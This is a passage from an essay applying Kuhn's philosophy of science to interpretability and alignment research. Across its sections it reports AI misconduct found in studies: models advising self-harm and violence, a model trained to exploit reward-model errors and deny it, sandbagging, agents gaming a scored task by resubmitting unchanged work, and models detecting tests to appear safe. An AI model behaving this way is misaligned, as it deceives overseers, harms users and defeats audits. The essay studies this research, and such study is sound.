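Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this on artificial data and recovered almost exactly the features they had put in, but their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. Later papers found many latents in language models that seemed to respond to one recognisable thing each. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey describes the problems that followed. Three of them show how the method works and where it fails:

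- Shrinkage. The penalty makes latents too small. If the right value of a latent is v, the autoencoder minimises (v − f)² + λf, so it chooses f = v − λ/2. With v = 1 and λ = 0.2, it reports 0.9.
- Absorption. Suppose that a network represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", two perpendicular directions with a value of 1 each. Two latents would cost 2λ, but one latent pointing halfway between them costs only 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore use a single latent for dogs, and its "animal" latent will respond to every animal except dogs.
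- Splitting. A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A small one misses features, but nobody has a principled way to decide when a large one has split them too finely.

Shrinkage was a good puzzle in Kuhn's sense because researchers knew what a solution should do, and several groups proposed fixes. Absorption and splitting are more troubling, because they suggest that sparsity may not be the right thing to aim for.

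### Anomalies or missing foundations

Bereska and Gavves called mechanistic interpretability preparadigmatic in a 2024 review. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites that description and points to the foundational problems that remain open. It relies partly on a 2025 survey of open problems led by Sharkey, though Sharkey rejects the label.

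Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. It inherited the idea that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. It also inherited methods, such as looking for whatever excites a neuron most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959. Within this paradigm he sees two smaller ones, which he calls waves. The first studied single neurons until polysemantic neurons brought it to a crisis. The second began with *Toy Models of Superposition* and relied on sparse autoencoders. He thinks it also entered a crisis, in 2025, and he calls a report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, on negative results with sparse autoencoders, "the straw that broke the camel's back".

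A commenter on the post with a background in neuroscience doubted that the inheritance is specific to that field, since almost every science disables part of a system to see what changes. The paradigm may also be a poor one. Daniel Tan, in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), recalls a thought experiment about applying such methods to a microprocessor, which people understand at every level. Disabling its parts one by one fails to reveal how it works. Sharkey largely accepts this second point, since he agrees that computational neuroscience has made limited progress. He also concedes that mechanistic interpretability could well be preparadigmatic if one regards it as part of machine learning instead.

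Kuhn held that only someone who has learned what to expect can notice an anomaly. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is surprising if one expects each neuron to have one meaning, and feature splitting is surprising if one expects a network to have a single correct set of features. Both are therefore anomalies for the people who held those expectations, which is some evidence that they had a paradigm.

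An anomaly may mean that the expectation was wrong. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should choose a decomposition that suits their purpose, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling any of them the only real level. On that view, two autoencoders of different sizes can both be useful, and feature splitting is not necessarily a failure.

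The trouble over definitions is different because it was there from the start. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and thought it important not to commit to one too early. Williams and colleagues add that people use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as a curve. The lack of an agreed definition isn't an anomaly, because it doesn't violate any expectation. People can work from an exemplar without one, but its absence makes it hard to say whether an autoencoder has found the features of a real network.

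Researchers also lack an agreed way to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two papers that gave seemingly valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model performing the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025) also raised the problem of incompatible explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to compare explanations by their virtues, including the five Kuhn listed: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They recognise that this won't settle every case. One explanation may be simpler because it involves fewer parts and another because it takes fewer words to state, so two people who value simplicity could still choose differently.

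Another option is to judge interpretability research by its uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers give up the ambition of understanding whole networks and measure progress by experiments that matter for safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability takes extra work but must then compete with methods that ignore the model's internals. It argues that only the work that wins these comparisons will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

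This is a fair warning, but the pragmatic approach has an advantage in Kuhn's terms. There are clear rules for deciding whether a method detects dangerous requests better than a simpler one, so two people who disagree about features can still agree on the answer. The drawback is that mechanistic interpretability would take its standards from machine learning, which *Zoom In* had tried to avoid.

Sharkey hopes to repair the foundations by decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. The method writes the weights as a sum of components and tries to make each component simple and to use as few as possible on any one input. A feature is then any input property that activates a component. Because the components must add up to the original weights, the method can't keep adding components the way an autoencoder can keep adding latents. Sharkey thinks this could in theory resolve splitting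 and absorption, but he says the methods are not yet robust enough to show it. He does not claim to have started a third wave. Adam Shai, commenting on the post, thought the approach looked much like the second wave with weights in place of activations.

Part of this dispute is about what "preparadigmatic" means. Shai suspected that people who use the word often just mean that the subject has no good paradigm yet, and another commenter proposed the term "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". This fits Kuhn's revised view, in which a school can have a paradigm that is too weak to support normal science.

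### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes a different approach from sparse autoencoders. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to look for what a model is ready to say. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens averages the effect of an internal activation on later outputs over many contexts. If an activation tends to make the model more likely to say "France", for example, researchers can label it "France" even when the model is not about to say the word.

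Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens finds. They compare it to the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing automatically and makes only a small part available for report and deliberate reasoning. In their experiments, the model could report what was in the J-space, hold something there when asked, and use the J-space for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When the J-space contains "France", the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic says that when its researchers prevented its model Claude from using the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

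This intervention is better evidence than a correlation would be, since the researchers changed the J-space and saw what the model could no longer do. It also shows that most of what Claude does doesn't use the J-space, so a lens that finds only what the model could put into words leaves a great deal unexplained. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, and adds that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

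The work supports Sharkey's claim about neuroscience quite well. It takes its main hypothesis from a theory that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop, and Anthropic invited both of them to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) assessed a result about a language model as specialists on the brain. It is less clear that the work continues the second wave, because the lens identifies representations by their effect on later words, so researchers can use it without deciding how finely an autoencoder should divide them.

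### How mechanistic interpretability does on the five tests

Mechanistic interpretability most resembles a Kuhnian paradigm in its shared exemplars. A newcomer can train the toy model whose features form a pentagon in an afternoon, see why it works, and then change the number of features or the function. Curve detectors serve as a similar exemplar for people who study real networks.

Mechanistic interpretability has no single community. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe a clash between its early researchers and others who were already interpreting language models, and who accused the newcomers of rediscovering their methods. The two groups published in different places. Much of the early work on mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and forums, and a search of one academic database for the term together with "machine learning" found 23 publications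 in 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to a productive exchange. Both groups now use some of the same methods, such as probing, so the division may be fading.

Solutions to puzzles are easier to check in toy networks than in real ones. A researcher who builds five features into a toy network can check whether an autoencoder has found them, but no such list of features exists for a language model. Researchers also need some assurance that an explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field depends on Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. No one yet knows whether a large network has an explanation that a person could follow.

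Mechanistic interpretability is weakest in its foundations. Authors still argue in print about what a feature is, whether features or mechanisms are more basic, and whether to judge an explanation by its truth or its usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose shared principles for the subject, including a definition of it, because they think it lacks them.

Results accumulate within the subject. *Toy Models of Superposition* led to sparse autoencoders, whose faults led to better autoencoders and to work on decomposing weights. So far, outsiders have less reason to build on these results. Teams have used interpretability in blind audits of deliberately misaligned models, but Sharkey describes the record of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks as mixed.

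The study of electricity was in a roughly similar position around 1760. Electricians had a shared exemplar but poor measurements, though they at least had the Leyden jar to explain. The pentagon, by contrast, is a network that researchers built to have something they could explain, and they have not yet agreed on what would count as explaining a language model.

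## Experiments on misaligned language models as a local paradigm

The pentagon network is useful because the people who built it know what is inside. Other alignment researchers apply the same idea to behaviour. They train a language model to have a known fault, study how the fault works, and test whether a remedy removes it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use, because it stands in for a more capable system with an unintended fault, which is harder to study.

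### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

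*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the controls they ran. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not have this effect either. This suggested that the flaws in the code mattered less than what they implied about the assistant, which in the main experiment was secretly harming the people it was supposed to help.

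To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

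The choice of questions can easily make this much difference. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer to one question 80 per cent of the time and never to any other. If the question is included in a set of eight, the model's overall rate of misaligned answers is 10 per cent. If it is included in a set of 56, the rate is 1.4 per cent.

The experiment is easy to repeat and vary, and other researchers soon used it as a ready-made test case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, studies a different training method. It tests that method on a model made misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and scores the model with the same 56 questions.

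### Explanations and remedies

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused broad misalignment. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

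To explain this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning. They chose 1,000 candidates out of 2.1 million latents and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations. The one with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

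Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Imitating a bad character makes bad advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. The damage also seemed easy to repair. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples in each step, the misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time.

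Later work made both the effect and the repair look less simple. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but among twelve open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one training run but not in another. The training data may matter as much as size, since Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters had a misalignment rate of 40 per cent when trained on different data. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training at the last point before misalignment appeared kept, on average, 93 per cent of what the model would have learned about the task.

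In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples and then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

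Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. One would expect neither result if fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character.

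Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different data. In one open model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines whether models with similar directions also use the same components.

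The most important correction came partly from the original team. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, re-examined three remedies:

- Mixing bad data with good. GPT-4o fine-tuned on one part insecure code and four parts ordinary helpful conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, 22.3 per cent were misaligned.
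- Training on good data afterwards. Models could pass the usual test and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code, even after 10,000 good examples.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training data that the bad behaviour is allowed or wanted, so that the model has less reason to become bad in general. Similar statements in later prompts then set off the misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning.

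Fine-tuning on the "educational" code, one of the original controls, also made GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, misaligned when the questions contained cues from the training prompts.

These groups clearly share an exemplar. They take the same experiment, change one part of it, and usually score the result in much the same way. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also compares a newer remedy, mixing in examples of a model describing itself, with two of the older ones. This comparison suggests that the groups agree on what a remedy is for, and so may be working on one puzzle.

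Researchers have made less progress on explanations. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival accounts make competing predictions, but each rests on its own combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another. For example, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona in GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues based their case against personas on open models. Domingues and colleagues propose a shared benchmark of 3,202 items that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and leaves out questions too close to the fine-tuning data. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. If so, some of the rival explanations may be about different kinds of misbehaviour.

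### Searching for a planted objective

In experiments on emergent misalignment, the researchers know what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault without being told what it was. They gave one model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it.

The model's objective was to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, which are programs that developers use during training to predict which answers people will prefer. Its training began with invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to answers with film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places, or chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to exploit most of them and to deny doing so.

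In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model and explained how to check that it has a general objective rather than a list of habits. They left five of the biases out of the model's behavioral training. The model exploited those five as well, although its training data only described them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams in the audit found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. The audit therefore showed that skilled people can find a planted objective when they have a developer's access. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider who can only talk to the model could find one.

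Other groups turned the audit into a repeatable method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if another model judged any of them correct. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for examining the model's internals generally helped less.

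Audits can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues report that their auditors could not reliably distinguish harmless models from ones that concealed their abilities.

### Researchers that are themselves models

If programs can plant a fault and score the search for it, perhaps they can also do the research in between. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten faults, including flattery, deception, social bias and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. The faults were ordinary weaknesses of small open models and had not been planted.

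For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the faulty model on one graphics chip, and received a score. It could also read the other agents' results and extend their code. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

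closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 50% but has a geometric mean of 0%, while a method that closes half the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

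For each of the ten faults, training with the agents' top method improved the model's performance on an additional benchmark that the agents never saw. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to suggest ideas about seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

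Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the method with the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average.

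The agents worked much as Kuhn's normal scientists do. Ninety-eight per cent of the methods they tried against flattery were variations on one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose only novel methods, the winning method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery in a test based on open-ended conversations.

A machine can set and score these problems, so their rules must be completely explicit. Kuhn did not require this of puzzles, because he thought that scientists learn to recognise a good solution partly by tacit knowledge. But Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight, where people may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Their experiment is good evidence that alignment contains puzzles in Kuhn's sense,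 but it provides little evidence about whether aligning a system more capable than its overseers is one of them.

Explicit rules also encourage cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

### Planted faults and unplanned ones

A fault that researchers plant may differ from one that arises by accident. *AuditBench* gives some reason to worry about this, because the way a behaviour was planted strongly affected how easy it was to find. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but much less often on models that learned it from examples. Nobody knows which of these an accidental fault would resemble. Taylor and colleagues think deliberately trained faults could be easier or harder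 to detect than accidental ones.

Wang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on thousands of wrong answers is artificial, but argue that something similar could happen in practice if bad examples slip into the training data, if an attacker puts them there, or if people supervising a very capable system reward wrong answers that they can't recognise. They also found one unintended fault in an internal version of GPT-4o that had been trained without safety data to answer every request. It sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. However, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but scored zero on the main test of emergent misalignment. Accidental misalignment may therefore be milder than misalignment induced on purpose, or that test may not detect it.

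Another difficulty, which Apollo Research and OpenAI raised in September 2025, is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Being studied can therefore change how the model behaves, a problem Franklin did not face with the Leyden jar.

Suppose that a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent. If further training makes it recognise 99 per cent of tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent. This looks like a tenfold improvement, but the model behaves exactly as before in ordinary use. For this reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception.

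In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, but this helps only to the extent that they can detect that awareness. They also call for new tests that are hard for a model to recognise as tests. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found causes a similar problem even without evaluation awareness, because a model can pass if the test lacks the cue that triggers its misaligned behaviour.

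Remedies may also stop working on more capable systems. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues' agents trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even a model 4.7 times as large is small by current standards. The researchers therefore tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

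This is closer to the case that worries people, but the score covered only the ten faults the agent was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are another reason for caution, because a researcher who studied insecure code only in small models might have concluded that emergent misalignment hardly ever happens.

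### A shared method without an agreed measure

Of the five tests, this research best meets the one for shared exemplars. The insecure-code experiment serves as a shared exemplar, as AlexNet did in deep learning. Newcomers can reproduce it and then change the data, the model or the remedy. The researchers also look more like one community than rival schools. They work at companies, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and they often collaborate. Marks, for example, co-wrote *AuditBench*, the replication of his own audit, and the institute's study of concealed abilities.

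Some of these puzzles are better than others. Finding an objective that researchers planted in a model is a better puzzle than most in alignment because the answer is known. Remedies for emergent misalignment also seemed to have a clear standard, until Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model could meet it and still be misaligned. That was progress, but it also means earlier groups had been solving an easier problem than they thought.

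Researchers on emergent misalignment take the general method for granted, but they define what they are measuring in different ways. Wang and colleagues count only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a model that merely says it wants more power does not count as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measure the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat worse. Researchers sometimes disagree about whether there is an effect to explain, whereas electricians could leave open how many electrical fluids there were because they agreed about when a spark had passed.

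Researchers who run these experiments do build on one another's results, and they check them more than alignment researchers usually seem to. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though the sample was tiny and had a single coder. By contrast, several groups have reproduced the emergent misalignment result, and some of them corrected it.

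Developers also use the results. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tested the technique under conditions closer to Anthropic's and found that it left less hidden misalignment there but did not eliminate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues write that methods from the blind audit informed later audits of production models.

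## Alignment as a specialty splitting off from machine learning

Kuhn thought that some sciences begin without rival schools. In *The Route to Normal Science* he exempts mathematics and astronomy, whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and fields such as biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. He doesn't explain the second exemption, but the likely reason is that the founders of such a field bring exemplars and standards with them. Biochemists could purify and analyse substances as chemists did, so they didn't need to argue over what counts as a chemical analysis.

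If alignment grew out of machine learning in the same way, it may never have been preparadigmatic, however much its researchers disagree.

### Specialties as species

Kuhn gave the exemption only half a sentence in 1962, but he later built much of his philosophy around such cases. In *The Road Since Structure*, his presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn (1990) observes that a revolution usually leaves more specialties than there were before. Some split off from one parent, as many sciences did from philosophy and medicine. Others start where two specialties seem to overlap, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. People often welcome this second kind as a reunification of the sciences, but the new field seldom merges with either parent. Over time it gets its own journals and professional society, and often university chairs, laboratories and departments.

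Kuhn had long compared a revolution to a mutation, but he later came to think speciation, the splitting of one species into two, was a better comparison. On his account, specialists stay separate because they share a lexicon that keeps them from communicating fully with outsiders, much as species stay separate because they don't interbreed.

A lexicon is a structured set of kind terms, words such as "dog" or "planet" that sort things into kinds. Two kinds in the same lexicon can't share a member unless one includes the other. A dog can also be a mammal, but it can't also be a cat. Kuhn calls this the no-overlap principle, and one of his examples is the change in the meaning of "planet" after Copernicus:

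| | In Ptolemy's astronomy | In Copernicus's astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | Star |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite |
| Earth | Centre of the universe, not a celestial body | Planet |

The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" overlap, since Mars belongs to both, but neither includes the other. A follower of Ptolemy therefore couldn't add the Copernican kind to his lexicon. He also couldn't state the Copernican claim that planets travel around the sun, because in his terms the sun is a planet and would have to travel around itself. He could still learn the Copernican lexicon, as people learn a second language, provided he remembered which lexicon he was using.

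With much reluctance, Kuhn came to believe that science needs these barriers between specialties. Specialists who share a lexicon can develop more powerful tools for a narrow range of problems, and many such groups can together solve more puzzles than a single group with one common language could. He warned that pursuing unity energetically might endanger the growth of knowledge.

### Viruses, hormones and genes

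The philosopher of science K. Brad Wray developed these remarks into a fuller theory. Wray (2011), in *Scientific specialization*, cites a count of physics specialties that rose from 19 in 1911 to 100 in 1954 and 205 in 1970, doubling about every 17 years. He argues that researchers sometimes respond to a persistent anomaly by creating a specialty to study it, while keeping the old theory for everything else.

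Wray's main examples of new specialties are endocrinology and virology. Physiologists had explained the coordination of certain bodily functions by the action of nerves, until the discovery of hormones led some of them to study chemical signals instead. Virology began when some bacteriologists and biochemists realised that certain agents were neither bacteria nor toxins. Sociologists tend to explain new specialties by career incentives, since a crowded field gives people a reason to leave. Wray replies that this doesn't explain how the new field they move into came to exist. According to a review of his book *Kuhn's Evolutionary Social Epistemology*, he also thinks specialisation directly increases accuracy, because isolated groups can build instruments and concepts for their own purposes.

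Vincenzo Politi accepts much of this but disagrees with Wray that revolutions and the creation of specialties are two kinds of change. In *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA*, he argues that founding a specialty is itself a revolution, though only for the scientists who move into it. They give up concepts and methods they were trained in and adopt new ones, while colleagues who stay behind may hardly notice.

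Politi also doubts that language separates specialties as much as Kuhn and Wray suppose. Bacteriologists understand what virologists mean by "virus" but have stopped using the term in their own work, so the two fields are about different things. Scientists from different specialties also collaborate routinely. In Politi's view, a more important barrier arises before the new field is established, when people disagree about whether its methods are promising enough to pursue.

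His own case is molecular biology. Alexander Bird, another philosopher, had used it against Kuhn. The discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 created major new fields, Bird argued, but it came out of no crisis and required little or no revision of existing paradigms. Politi answers that the revolution lay in the creation of the new discipline, to which the double helix was only one contribution:

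1. Geneticists could trace how traits pass from parents to offspring, but not what a gene is made of. In 1936 Hermann Muller wrote that the geneticist was "helpless to analyze these properties further" and called for physicists and chemists.
2. Erwin Chargaff found in the 1940s that DNA contains as much of its two larger bases, taken together, as of its two smaller ones. Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins collected X-ray data at King's College London.
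3. James Watson and Francis Crick combined this evidence in their model of two strands. Each larger base on one strand pairs with a smaller base on the other, so the totals have to match.
4. The structure did not explain how cells use hereditary information. For that, researchers also had to study RNA, which was harder to observe by X-ray methods, and they borrowed ideas from information theory. Sydney Brenner worked with Crick on the genetic code.

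Politi's reply to Bird is only partly convincing. Muller was complaining about a limit of genetics, and nothing he described contradicted what geneticists expected, so his complaint is weak evidence of a crisis in Kuhn's sense. But Politi is right that the founders of molecular biology had to develop new methods and concepts, and that these changed the meaning of at least one important term. Molecular biologists define a gene by its structure, whereas classical geneticists define it by its role in heredity. Both meanings are still in use because people who study populations or breed animals need the older one.

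Two details of this history are useful for judging alignment. First, scientists were already using the name "molecular biology" in the 1930s, long before the discipline existed, so having a name is little evidence of being a field. Second, molecular biology began with distinct schools, even though the fields it came from were mature. Researchers in Britain concentrated on structure and those in the United States on the transmission of information, while a group in Paris had its own idea of what the discipline should be. But the British and American schools were mostly dividing the work, and they could use each other's results.

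### Three words with two meanings

If alignment is becoming a separate specialty, its terms should differ from machine learning's in ways that are hard to translate. Three terms are good candidates.

"Alignment" has an older use in machine translation, where it means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. For example, "black" in "the black cat" aligns with "noir" in "le chat noir". The shared name is a coincidence and doesn't hinder anyone.

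"Robustness" is closer to a real difference. In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs change. Alignment researchers also want to know whether the model's goals stay the same. Suppose a program learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When someone moves the coin, the program jumps over every obstacle, runs past the coin and stops at the right-hand end. A machine learning researcher would record a drop in the score, and an alignment researcher would add that the program kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. This distinction divides an existing kind into two smaller ones, which the no-overlap principle allows.

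"Reward hacking" looks most like Kuhn's example of the planets. In reinforcement learning, the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose a designer wants a program to finish a boat race, and gives it 10 points for each buoy it hits and 100 for finishing. With 20 buoys on the course, a boat that hits them all and finishes earns 300 points. If the buoys reappear, a boat that circles, hitting the same three 50 times each, earns 1,500 points and never finishes. By the usual definition the circling boat has found the better policy, but alignment researchers call this reward hacking and count it as a failure.

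But a machine learning researcher can express the complaint without learning a new lexicon, by saying that the designer chose the wrong reward. Both groups also mean the same thing by "reward". The *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last writings explains that he placed terms such as "force" outside the usual hierarchies of kinds, because people learn them together with a law such as F = ma. "Reward" is a similar term, since students learn it together with the rule that an agent maximises it, and researchers in both fields use that rule. (Kuhn was still working out how to treat these terms when he died in 1996.)

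So the barrier between the vocabularies of alignment and machine learning is low, but the barrier within alignment may be higher. Kuhn allowed members of a specialty to define their terms differently, but he required their lexicons to have the same structure. Alignment researchers don't meet this condition even for "misaligned", since some count only departures from a target and others also count harmful behaviour. By Kuhn's standard, either group may find it easier to talk to some machine learning researchers than to the other group.

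### Separate institutions, shared conferences

Alignment has acquired some of the institutions Kuhn expected of a new specialty. It has courses for newcomers and the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and discuss work that might not suit a conference. Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety, though by mid-2025 both had dropped "safety" from their names. Such institutions are weak evidence of a new specialty because people also want them for their prestige.

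Alignment's links with machine learning are at least as strong. Roytburg and Miller found thousands of papers on safety and ethics at conferences in machine learning and language technology. Only some of these papers concern alignment, but they suggest that alignment researchers still publish at these conferences. Many researchers who experiment on misaligned models work for the companies that build the most capable models.

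Methods also move between alignment and machine learning in both directions. In 2017 Christiano and others trained programs by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Developers of language models later made this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of training. Alignment researchers now use sparse autoencoders and adversarial training, which came from machine learning. This exchange counts against treating alignment as a separate specialty, just as frequent interbreeding normally keeps two populations from becoming separate species.

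The boundary is also in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three ideas of what the wider field is:

- AI safety is all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation.
- AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause.
- AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and try to reduce them.

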